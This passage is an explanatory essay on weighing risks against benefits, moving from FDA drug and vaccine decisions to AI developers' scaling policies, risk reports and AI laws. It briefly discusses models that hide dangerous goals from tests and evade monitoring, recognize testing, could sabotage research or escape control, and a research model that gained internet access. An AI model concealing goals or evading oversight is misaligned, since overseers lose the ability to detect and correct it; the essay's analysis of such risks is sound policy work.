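One in five of the clotting cases so far had been fatal, so seven cases would mean between one and two deaths. The vaccine was therefore better than no vaccine even for younger women, though not by much. The comparison was more favorable for men, because officials had confirmed no cases in men vaccinated since its authorization. The advisers voted ten to four to resume its use for all adults, and the agencies ended the pause on April 23 and added a warning.

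But most American women could get a different vaccine that did not cause these clots. The table compares the vaccine with no vaccination, so it overstates what younger women would have lost if officials had restricted it. Denmark, where infections were low and other vaccines were on the way, dropped the vaccine from its national program in May.

In December 2021, CDC recommended other COVID-19 vaccines over Johnson & Johnson's. In May 2022, FDA limited the Johnson & Johnson vaccine to adults who could not or would not take another. By then FDA had confirmed 60 cases of a rare clotting disorder after vaccination, including nine deaths, or about one death for every two million doses. The estimated death rate had changed little since regulators paused the vaccine's use in April 2021, but other vaccines were now plentiful. FDA ended the authorization in 2023 at the company's request.

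### Harm from approval and harm from delay

Regulators can err by approving a harmful drug or by keeping a good one from patients. Critics argue that the FDA fears approving a harmful drug far more, because its victims can be identified and have lawyers and grieving families, while people who die waiting for a good drug rarely learn that it could have saved them. In 1974 Alexander Schmidt, then head of the FDA, complained that he could not find any case in which a congressional committee had investigated the agency for failing to approve a drug, while hearings about drugs it had approved were too frequent to count.

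The FDA's best-known success was keeping thalidomide off the US market. The drug, a sedative that many pregnant women took for nausea, caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies worldwide. President Kennedy gave a medal to Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who refused to approve it.

However, patients can push regulators toward faster approval. In 1988 AIDS activists surrounded FDA's headquarters to demand quicker access to experimental drugs, and the agency sped up its procedures. In 1992 Congress let FDA charge companies fees, which paid for more reviewers, and the agency agreed to deadlines. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that at most 56,000 years had been lost to drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. But Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported the same year that drugs approved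 just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, though FDA disputed some of their data.

The bias therefore seems to depend on whether the people who would benefit know who they are. People with AIDS and women with severe bowel symptoms knew, and they organized. The parents of a child who died of rotavirus in 2002 probably didn't know that a vaccine had existed. People are also unlikely to campaign for a new product that would be worth $50 a year to each of them.

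### What the 1962 drug law cost

In 1962, after thalidomide, Congress required companies to prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe. Companies had introduced an average of more than 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the law, but only about 16 a year in the years after it. In a 1973 study, the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure how much patients lost as a result.

He used the earlier relationship between drug sales and new drugs to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the law, and he attributed the entire shortfall to it. He then used sales of new drugs to estimate the lost consumer surplus. He also looked for savings from keeping useless drugs off the market but found little, because doctors seemed to have stopped prescribing such drugs fairly soon even without the law. He concluded that the law cost patients as much as a 5 to 10 percent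 tax on their drug purchases, or $250 million to $500 million a year.

Other economists objected that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962 and had also fallen abroad. Researchers may have run out of easy discoveries, and thalidomide would have made companies more careful even without a new law. Sales are also a poor measure of how well a drug works. A doctor who sees a few patients recover often can't tell whether they would have recovered without the drug, which is why Congress wanted trials.

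In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas compared the United States with Britain, where the rules were looser. During the 1960s, new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. The comparison suggests the law explains part of the American decline, but much less than Peltzman assumed. It does not measure how valuable the missing drugs would have been.

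### How much proof to ask for

The FDA usually wants a trial result that a useless drug would produce at most 2.5 percent of the time. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat argue that this threshold should depend on the disease. A stricter threshold keeps out more useless drugs but rejects more good ones, and rejecting a good drug is worse when patients will soon die without it. They used data on the harm each disease does to find the threshold with the lowest expected harm.

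The table shows how the method works with made-up numbers. In this example, half of the drugs that companies test are effective, and at the usual threshold the trial would detect an effective drug 85 percent of the time.

| How bad it is to approve a useless drug, compared with rejecting a good one | Best threshold: chance of approving a useless drug | Chance of rejecting a good drug |
|---|---|---|
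| One-tenth as bad | 23% | 1% |
| Equally bad | 7% | 7% |
| Four times as bad | 2.5% | 15% |
| Ten times as bad | 1.2% | 23% |

In this example, a regulator who uses the 2.5 percent threshold treats approving a useless drug as four times as bad as rejecting a good one. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, Isakov and colleagues calculated that the best threshold is 23.9 to 27.8 percent. For prostate cancer, which is usually much less deadly, they calculated 1.2 to 1.5 percent. They therefore think the FDA's usual threshold is far too strict for some diseases and slightly too lenient for others.

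The results depend on how many of the drugs work. If only one in ten did, the best threshold in the first row of the table would drop from 23 to about 7 percent. A lenient threshold also gives companies less reason to run good trials, and doctors would end up giving dying patients more drugs that do nothing. But the FDA's framework already lets reviewers accept weaker evidence for serious diseases, and Isakov and colleagues offer a way to check whether reviewers adjust the standard by a sensible amount.

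### What changes when the harm is a catastrophe

A woman who took alosetron risked her own health for relief from her own symptoms. FDA could ask whether the drug was a good bet for her, which is the ex ante reasoning that Frick applies to vaccinating a child. Regulators can't use surveys of users to settle how much risk people should bear from a product they never use. Drug regulators occasionally face this problem. When FDA reviews opioids, for instance, it counts harm to people other than the patient, because patients' relatives and others may misuse the pills.

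Harm to one patient from a drug is also mostly independent of harm to others, so cases appear one by one. If the FDA had underestimated the danger of phenylpropanolamine by a factor of five, the drug would have killed several hundred people a year, and the extra deaths would have given researchers more evidence against it.

Regulators could also correct their mistakes. They suspended RotaShield after 15 reports of harm and Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after six. A sudden catastrophe may happen before regulators receive any such reports. They could compensate by demanding stronger proof before approval, but an ordinary trial soon becomes useless as the standard rises. If approving a bad product were 10,000 times as bad as rejecting a good one, the best threshold in the example above would reject about 94 percent of good products.

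The bias toward caution may not carry over either. Before the first catastrophe, there are no victims to testify. Meanwhile, millions of people enjoy the product every day, and its maker can report the losses a delay would cause. An official who blocks the product may never be able to show that it would have caused a disaster.

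## How AI developers and AI laws decide

In the United States, a drug company needs the FDA's approval to sell a new drug, but an AI developer can release a model without any agency's approval. The developer mostly has to satisfy rules that it wrote itself and can change. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now require the largest developers to explain how they manage the worst risks. Of these laws, only the European one lets officials take a model off the market.

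### How capability thresholds work

AI developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets its thresholds in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). One is the ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon.

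Under the 2025 rules, Anthropic first checked whether a new model was notably more capable than the last one it had fully tested. If so, staff tested whether the model was likely to reach any threshold. If they could not show that it was safely below a threshold, the company had to treat the model as having crossed it and add the matching safeguards before release. These were mainly filters against dangerous requests and protection against theft. Anthropic added them for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold.

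A threshold applies to what a model can do in a test, not to the chance of harm. A model that can help someone make a virus crosses the same threshold whether it has a thousand users or 100 million, although the danger may be very different.

Benefits hardly enter into these rules. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it had weighed risks and benefits when it developed its standards, but once the standards were set, a model past the threshold needed the safeguards however useful it was. Like a fixed limit on risk, this requirement protects the decision from commercial pressure before a launch. Most users lose little, since the developer can add the safeguards and release the model anyway. The main exceptions are people such as biologists, whose harmless questions the filters sometimes block. But if no available safeguard is good enough, the developer has to give up the whole benefit of releasing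 the model or change the rule.

### What four companies say about tolerable risk

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers' policies in December 2025, and all twelve scored badly on defining how much risk the developer would tolerate. The table compares four developers. The entries for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta describe their 2025 frameworks.

| Developer | Tolerable risk | Can benefits or rivals' conduct justify release? |
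|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2026 policy) | No number; ratings such as "low" | Yes, both |
| OpenAI | No number; safeguards must sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm | It may relax safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without them |
| Google DeepMind | No number; risk must be "acceptable" | Its own safeguards may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |
| Meta | No number; a model should not "uniquely enable" a catastrophe | Yes, it considers benefits and what existing tools already allow |

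OpenAI defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But a regulator applying the expected-value rule would also need to know how likely the harm is, and none of the four sets a maximum probability.

OpenAI attached conditions to its exception for rivals. It promised to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Under Meta's looser wording, a model could make an attack much easier and still pass if attackers could have carried it out with other tools. Ziosi and colleagues described this problem of shifting baselines in their April 2026 review.

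### Why Anthropic dropped its promise

Anthropic first published its policy in 2023. Until February 2026, the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risk "below acceptable levels". The promise applied regardless of what other companies did.

The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, it recommends that a developer whose models could automate AI research should be able to make a strong argument that even a team backed by a powerful government could not use or steal those models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting such standards alone.

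Anthropic gave up the promise because it thought keeping it might one day do more harm than good. It argues that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one company paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen".

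Anthropic is still firmly committed to keeping at least its current protections against weapons misuse and to publishing a risk report every three to six months. Each report must contain a *risk-benefit determination*, which explains whether Anthropic believes the benefits justify the risks, and why. The chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision. If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks anyway, they also need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who elect most of the board.

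Anthropic will also delay a model in two situations. One is when the model could automate AI research and Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The other is when every competitor that has or will soon have such a model has strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. The first may never arise, because several leading companies have similar capabilities.

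Critics worry most about losing a fixed point at which the company has to stop. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told *Time* in February 2026 that danger could now build up gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. This is a serious objection, but the old rule was also weak because Anthropic could always change it, and did so before the rule required it to stop.

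Anthropic has also changed its thresholds. In May 2026 it narrowed its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons to models that can replace scarce human experts. In July it revised its threshold for automated research, which it counts as crossed if AI doubles the pace of AI progress, so that one year brings two years' worth. If progress normally made training 9 times more effective in a year, the doubled pace would make it 81 times more effective. The July revision clarified that AI would not cross the threshold by merely keeping progress steady as other sources of progress ran out, however much it was contributing.

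Anthropic explains that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady pace of progress does not show. But Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August report, no longer expects developers to honor a threshold when a model has technically crossed it but seems harmless. He expects them to move the threshold, and to hold back a model that seems dangerous even if it has not crossed one. He accepts that companies must sometimes relax their rules, but wants much stronger reasons when a model is about to trigger the rule being relaxed. Otherwise, the threshold does little to protect the public when the company is tempted to ignore it.

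### What Anthropic counts as a benefit

Anthropic made the first determination in one short paragraph of its February 2026 *Risk Report*. It had rated the risk of catastrophe as low or very low in each of the four areas it examined. It concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because continuing it kept the company in a position to do various beneficial things.

It sorts these into three groups. Anthropic can direct AI toward especially useful work, and it gives nonprofits a discount of 70 to 75 percent. It can develop safety methods that other companies copy. It can also warn governments and the public about dangers it sees early because it builds some of the most capable models.

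Unlike every cost-benefit analysis discussed so far, Anthropic's approach counts the value of staying among the leading developers. It does not add up what Claude is worth to its users, although economists have estimated that generative AI as a whole brings Americans $183 billion a year in consumer surplus. The benefit of staying among the leaders is much the same for every profitable model, so it can't help the company decide which releases are worth making.

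The argument is also hard to check. If Anthropic's example makes other companies slightly less likely to cause a catastrophe, the benefit could be enormous, as in Greenblatt's case for open models. But Anthropic may also speed up its rivals, who can copy its methods, train on Claude's answers and attract more investment. Anthropic calls this a "difficult-to-analyze caveat" and does not know whether faster AI development raises or lowers the overall danger. Its effect on other companies is therefore the largest term in the calculation, but could be either a net benefit or a net harm.

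None of this matters much if the risk really is very low, since almost any benefit would outweigh it. Anthropic expects the section on benefits to matter more if the risks grow.

In August, Anthropic raised its rating for harm from *misaligned* models, which act against their developer's intentions, from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It made the same change to its rating for the risk from automated research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) attributes the concern to Claude writing most of the code that Anthropic added to its products, and to AI making the company's research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Anthropic still concluded that its work passed the cost-benefit test.

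Mowshowitz lists the benefits Anthropic gave this time: holding back a model with dangerous hacking skills, refusing to allow certain military and surveillance uses, supporting state safety laws, and publishing the risk reports themselves. Several of these limit harm from Anthropic's own models. Keeping a dangerous model from the public, for example, prevents damage only because Anthropic built the model. Anthropic can reply that someone else would have built it and taken less care. That may be true, but then the case depends on how rivals would behave rather than on what Anthropic's products do for people.

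Mowshowitz sees merit in several of the claims but points out that a company cannot be objective about whether its own existence benefits the world.

Anthropic describes its users' gains in its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). The examples include a lawyer in India who started reading *Hamlet*, a worker in Colombia who had time to cook with their mother, and health officials in Africa who now finish their reports on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour. The report covers both the dispersed benefits that the standard example assumes and a few much larger ones. A better risk-benefit determination would include an estimate of how much a particular model adds to these benefits.

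### How much the risk ratings can bear

A determination is unreliable if the risk rating it is based on is unreliable. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic based its February rating for automated research mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because its models were already passing most of its tests. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all agreed, about 17 percent of the staff could still disagree.

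METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" and had overlooked the danger of research speeding up greatly before AI fully automates it. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on evidence that appeared after the model's release and would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

The August report has a more careful structure. As Mowshowitz explains, it breaks the danger from misaligned models into parts, and for each part

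expected harm = chance that the problem exists × harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards miss.

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a model has a hidden dangerous goal, the harm would be $10 trillion, and safeguards fail to prevent 10 percent of that harm. The expected loss is $1 billion a year, well below the standard product's $5 billion benefit.

Safeguards may be more likely to fail when testing has failed, because a model that hid its goals from every test might also hide its actions from the company's monitoring. If safeguards then missed 90 percent of the harm, the expected loss would be $9 billion, and the verdict would change. Mowshowitz makes this objection to Anthropic's claim that its safeguards would be somewhat likely to limit the harm from widespread, unnoticed misalignment.

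Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges the related possibilities that models can hide more than the company believes and that they more often recognize when they are being tested. Anthropic also asked Claude to review the assessment, which is odd because the question is how far to trust Claude.

The August report does give numbers for attacks with new biological weapons. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic put the chance that a capable group would attempt such a weapon at 1 to 10 percent, the chance of success at 1 to 10 percent, and the chance that the weapon would cause a disaster at 5 to 20 percent per decade. Multiplying these gives a chance of disaster between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. With ten groups, it would be between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the range Mowshowitz reports. He thinks several of the inputs are much too low.

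Even so, the upper figure is alarming. Anthropic notes that a 1 percent yearly chance of another disaster like COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage each year, and it thinks a new weapon could do at least ten times as much damage as such a disaster. If the expected damage from the COVID-like disaster is $200 billion a year, then a 1 in 50 chance per decade of a disaster ten times worse means an expected loss of about $400 billion a year. A model that raised that expected loss by only 1 percent would add $4 billion a year, nearly the whole benefit of the standard product. Calling the risk "low" therefore doesn't settle whether a release is worthwhile.

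The ratings also depend on safeguards being switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in the filters, which Anthropic disclosed in August. The system had wrongly treated the contractors' conversations as internal use, giving about 50,000 people access without the filters. There is no sign that any of them wanted a weapon, but a company that missed a gap for that long should allow for others.

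Outside review might catch more of these problems. In Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers call their work "relatively lightweight" because they saw only the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. In October 2026 the company gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's and gave up its veto over their reports, but kept the right to require narrow redactions. Its policy still requires an external review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if a report both covers models that can automate AI research and leaves out important information.

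### When every company points to its rivals

The argument from marginal risk can be correct for each company and still lead to a bad result for everyone. Suppose two companies can each offer the standard product, with a yearly chance of catastrophe of 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. The danger grows with the total number of users, and if one company withholds its product, all its users switch to the other.

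Suppose two companies can each sell a version of the same product. Whether one or both sell it, users gain $5 billion a year and the expected loss from a catastrophe is $10 billion a year. Each company can truthfully say that withholding its version would not reduce the expected loss if the other kept selling. But if both withheld it, society would be $5 billion a year better off.

Anthropic's policy recommends that independent bodies, probably backed by national laws, decide which developers have shown that their systems are safe. When the company uses the marginal argument to justify going ahead despite a high risk across the industry, the policy requires it to disclose how it compares with rivals and what it has done to encourage regulation. The company still has an incentive to go ahead, but it must say openly that the total danger is high.

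The argument that users could get an equally dangerous model elsewhere is weakest for the leading company. If no other company has a comparable model, users have no such alternative, and releasing the model may also show rivals what is possible.

### Models that companies kept back

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to offer its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. Its *System Card* (2026) explains that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic gave the model to selected organizations that maintain important software, to use only for defending against attacks.

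According to a footnote, Anthropic's scaling policy did not require this. The policy has no threshold for hacking, and Anthropic judged that the catastrophic risks it does cover remained low. The company's general judgment led it to be more cautious than its formal rules required. That is an encouraging sign about the people who made the decision, but less so about the rules, which are supposed to ensure caution even when the people in charge would rather go ahead.

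The public probably lost less from the restriction than it seems. When a software company repairs a flaw found with an AI model, everyone who uses the software is safer, including people who never use the model. According to Anthropic's public benefit report, defenders have found more than 33,000 serious flaws with Claude. The vetting was imperfect, however. Mowshowitz notes that a few contractors got unrestricted access to Mythos Preview by exploiting a weakness, although Anthropic reviewed the logs and considered the risk low.

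Another unreleased model is weaker evidence of caution. The August report describes a "Model 2" that is somewhat more capable than Anthropic's best released model and that staff use heavily for programming and research. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it never intends to release, and that Model 2 is one of them. Some readers took the lack of a release as a sign that the model was too dangerous to sell. Mowshowitz thinks it may be specialized for internal work, or that Anthropic may not want to speed up its rivals.

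In August 2026, OpenAI also announced a two-week pause in some of its training and delayed its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. It has since released Astra. It also stopped training and testing its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

If the next model would be worth $5 billion a year more to users than the current one, an eleven-day pause would cost them about $150 million in lost benefits. A pause that lowered the yearly chance of the standard catastrophe by even 1 in 50,000 would be worth more than that within a year. The company may lose much more than users do, because customers can switch to a rival during the pause.

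OpenAI described its new rules in "Managing frontier AI risk" (November 2026). It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model must also pass one review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

The company has also adopted *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British law has required them for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. A safety case requires the developer to show why a disaster is unlikely, whereas a list of passed tests can miss dangers that nobody thought to test for. Someone must still decide how safe is safe enough. If the developer both writes and judges the case, it may accept a weak argument because the launch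 date is near.

On November 24, 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their strongest internal models could be safely released. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. These opinions are hard to weigh because they are anonymous and nobody has published a survey showing how common they are. But the employees have seen models that outsiders cannot test, and they hold these doubts even though many have a financial interest in releasing the models.

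Some staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic correctly replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Someone could steal the model, or it could sabotage the research it helps with. Internal use therefore leaves part of the danger while giving the public none of the direct benefit. For the most capable systems, the decision to train a model and use it internally may matter more than the decision to release it.

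### The case for open release

Some developers instead publish their models' weights. Researchers can then study a model without the developer's permission, hospitals can run it without sending patients' records to another company, and competition keeps prices down. Users also don't depend on a firm that might raise its prices or shut down the service. People who fear that a few companies or governments will control advanced AI often see open models as the best protection against that.

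Defenders of open models also argue that critics have rarely shown how much danger these models add. In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues reviewed studies of misuse and found that most had not compared open models with what people could already do using search engines or other tools. They recommended first assessing existing dangers and defenses, then asking what the model changes and how easily society could adapt. The same year, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights, but advised the government to keep watching for signs of danger.

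OpenAI tried to measure the added danger before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Since anyone can retrain an open model, OpenAI's researchers trained one to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. The retrained version was less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its threshold for high risk. It was only slightly better at biology than other open models. These results contributed to the company's decision to publish.

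This is a good test because it covers what a determined attacker could do with the model as well as how the original behaves. But attackers will have years to improve on the researchers' methods, and the developer can't take the model back. The comparison with existing open models also has the moving baseline problem. The case for open release is strongest for models well behind the best closed ones, because developers will already have learned from the closed models what similar abilities can do.

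### What current laws require

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. A code of practice from 2025 explains how they can comply. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta declined. In a model framework that METR (2025) based mainly on the code, the developer identifies the risks, analyzes them, and then decides whether they are acceptable.

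A company that signs the EU's AI code of practice must set criteria in advance for deciding whether to go ahead with a model. These are usually tiers of risk based on the model's abilities, including at least one tier the model has not reached. The company must justify its criteria, leave a margin for errors in its tests and safeguards, and go ahead only if it finds both each risk and the overall risk acceptable. The code does not require the company to weigh benefits at this step, though the company can still let them influence how much risk it calls acceptable. The company must also send a report on the model to the EU's AI Office, and the European Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

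California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

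HSE's published limit for major accidents also starts at 50 deaths, but it sets a maximum frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year, while California's law sets none. The California law requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, follow it, report serious incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns. The state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation, but the law doesn't let it stop a release. A company that openly accepted a large risk in its framework might not break any rule by taking it.

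The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 would have prohibited the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The governor signed it that December on condition that the legislature would bring it close to California's law. The amended act, which applies from 2027, instead relies on published plans and requires companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours. California's governor had vetoed a bill with a similar prohibition, SB 1047, in 2024.

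The word "unreasonable" would have made the product's benefits relevant again. American courts often judge whether someone took reasonable care by comparing the burden of a precaution with the probability of the harm multiplied by the loss, a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. If the precaution is to withhold a product, the burden is the benefit that users lose. In the standard example, the burden of $5 billion is larger than the expected loss of $1 billion, so releasing the product would count as reasonable. The prohibition would have worked much like the break-even test, with a court checking the company's numbers afterward.

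### Bills that would let officials say no

Three proposals in Congress would go further, according to Transformer's "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026). None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the new regulator block a dangerous model, but it would not set binding federal safety standards for developers to meet.
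- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, much as the FDA approves drugs.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast models' abilities grow. It would also make developers liable when their models harm other people in ways the developer did not intend.

Liability brings benefits into the decision indirectly, since a company that expects to pay for the damage its product causes has a reason to release it only if it will earn more than the damage costs. But the standard catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, which no AI company could pay. Liability should therefore work better against frequent, moderate harms than against the rare disasters that most worry the bill's supporters.

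A developer's staff may use a dangerous model for research before the company needs approval to release it. Inspectors inside the company could deal with this risk earlier. However, most measures in the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to start, and developers now replace their best models several times in that period.

The table shows who would decide under each approach, and whether benefits count.

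| Rule | May benefits justify the risk? | Who judges the risk | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2026 policy | Yes, and the company has to explain how | Its chief executive and safety officer | The same two people, or the board and trust if rivals' conduct is a major reason for going ahead |
| EU law and code of practice | Not part of the code's test | The developer, which reports to the AI Office | The developer or the European Commission |
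| California's SB 53 | The developer may decide | The developer | The developer |
| New York's amended RAISE Act | The developer may decide | The developer | The developer |
| The bills in Congress | Depends on how officials define a dangerous model | The new regulator | The new regulator |

If Congress passes one of these bills, it will matter whether the definition of a dangerous model lets the regulator consider benefits. A regulator who could consider only the danger might have to block a model that helped researchers cure diseases, as the Delaney Clause would have banned saccharin. If benefits also counted, companies would claim that their models were about to cure diseases, and the regulator could reasonably ask for evidence that the cures depended on a public release.
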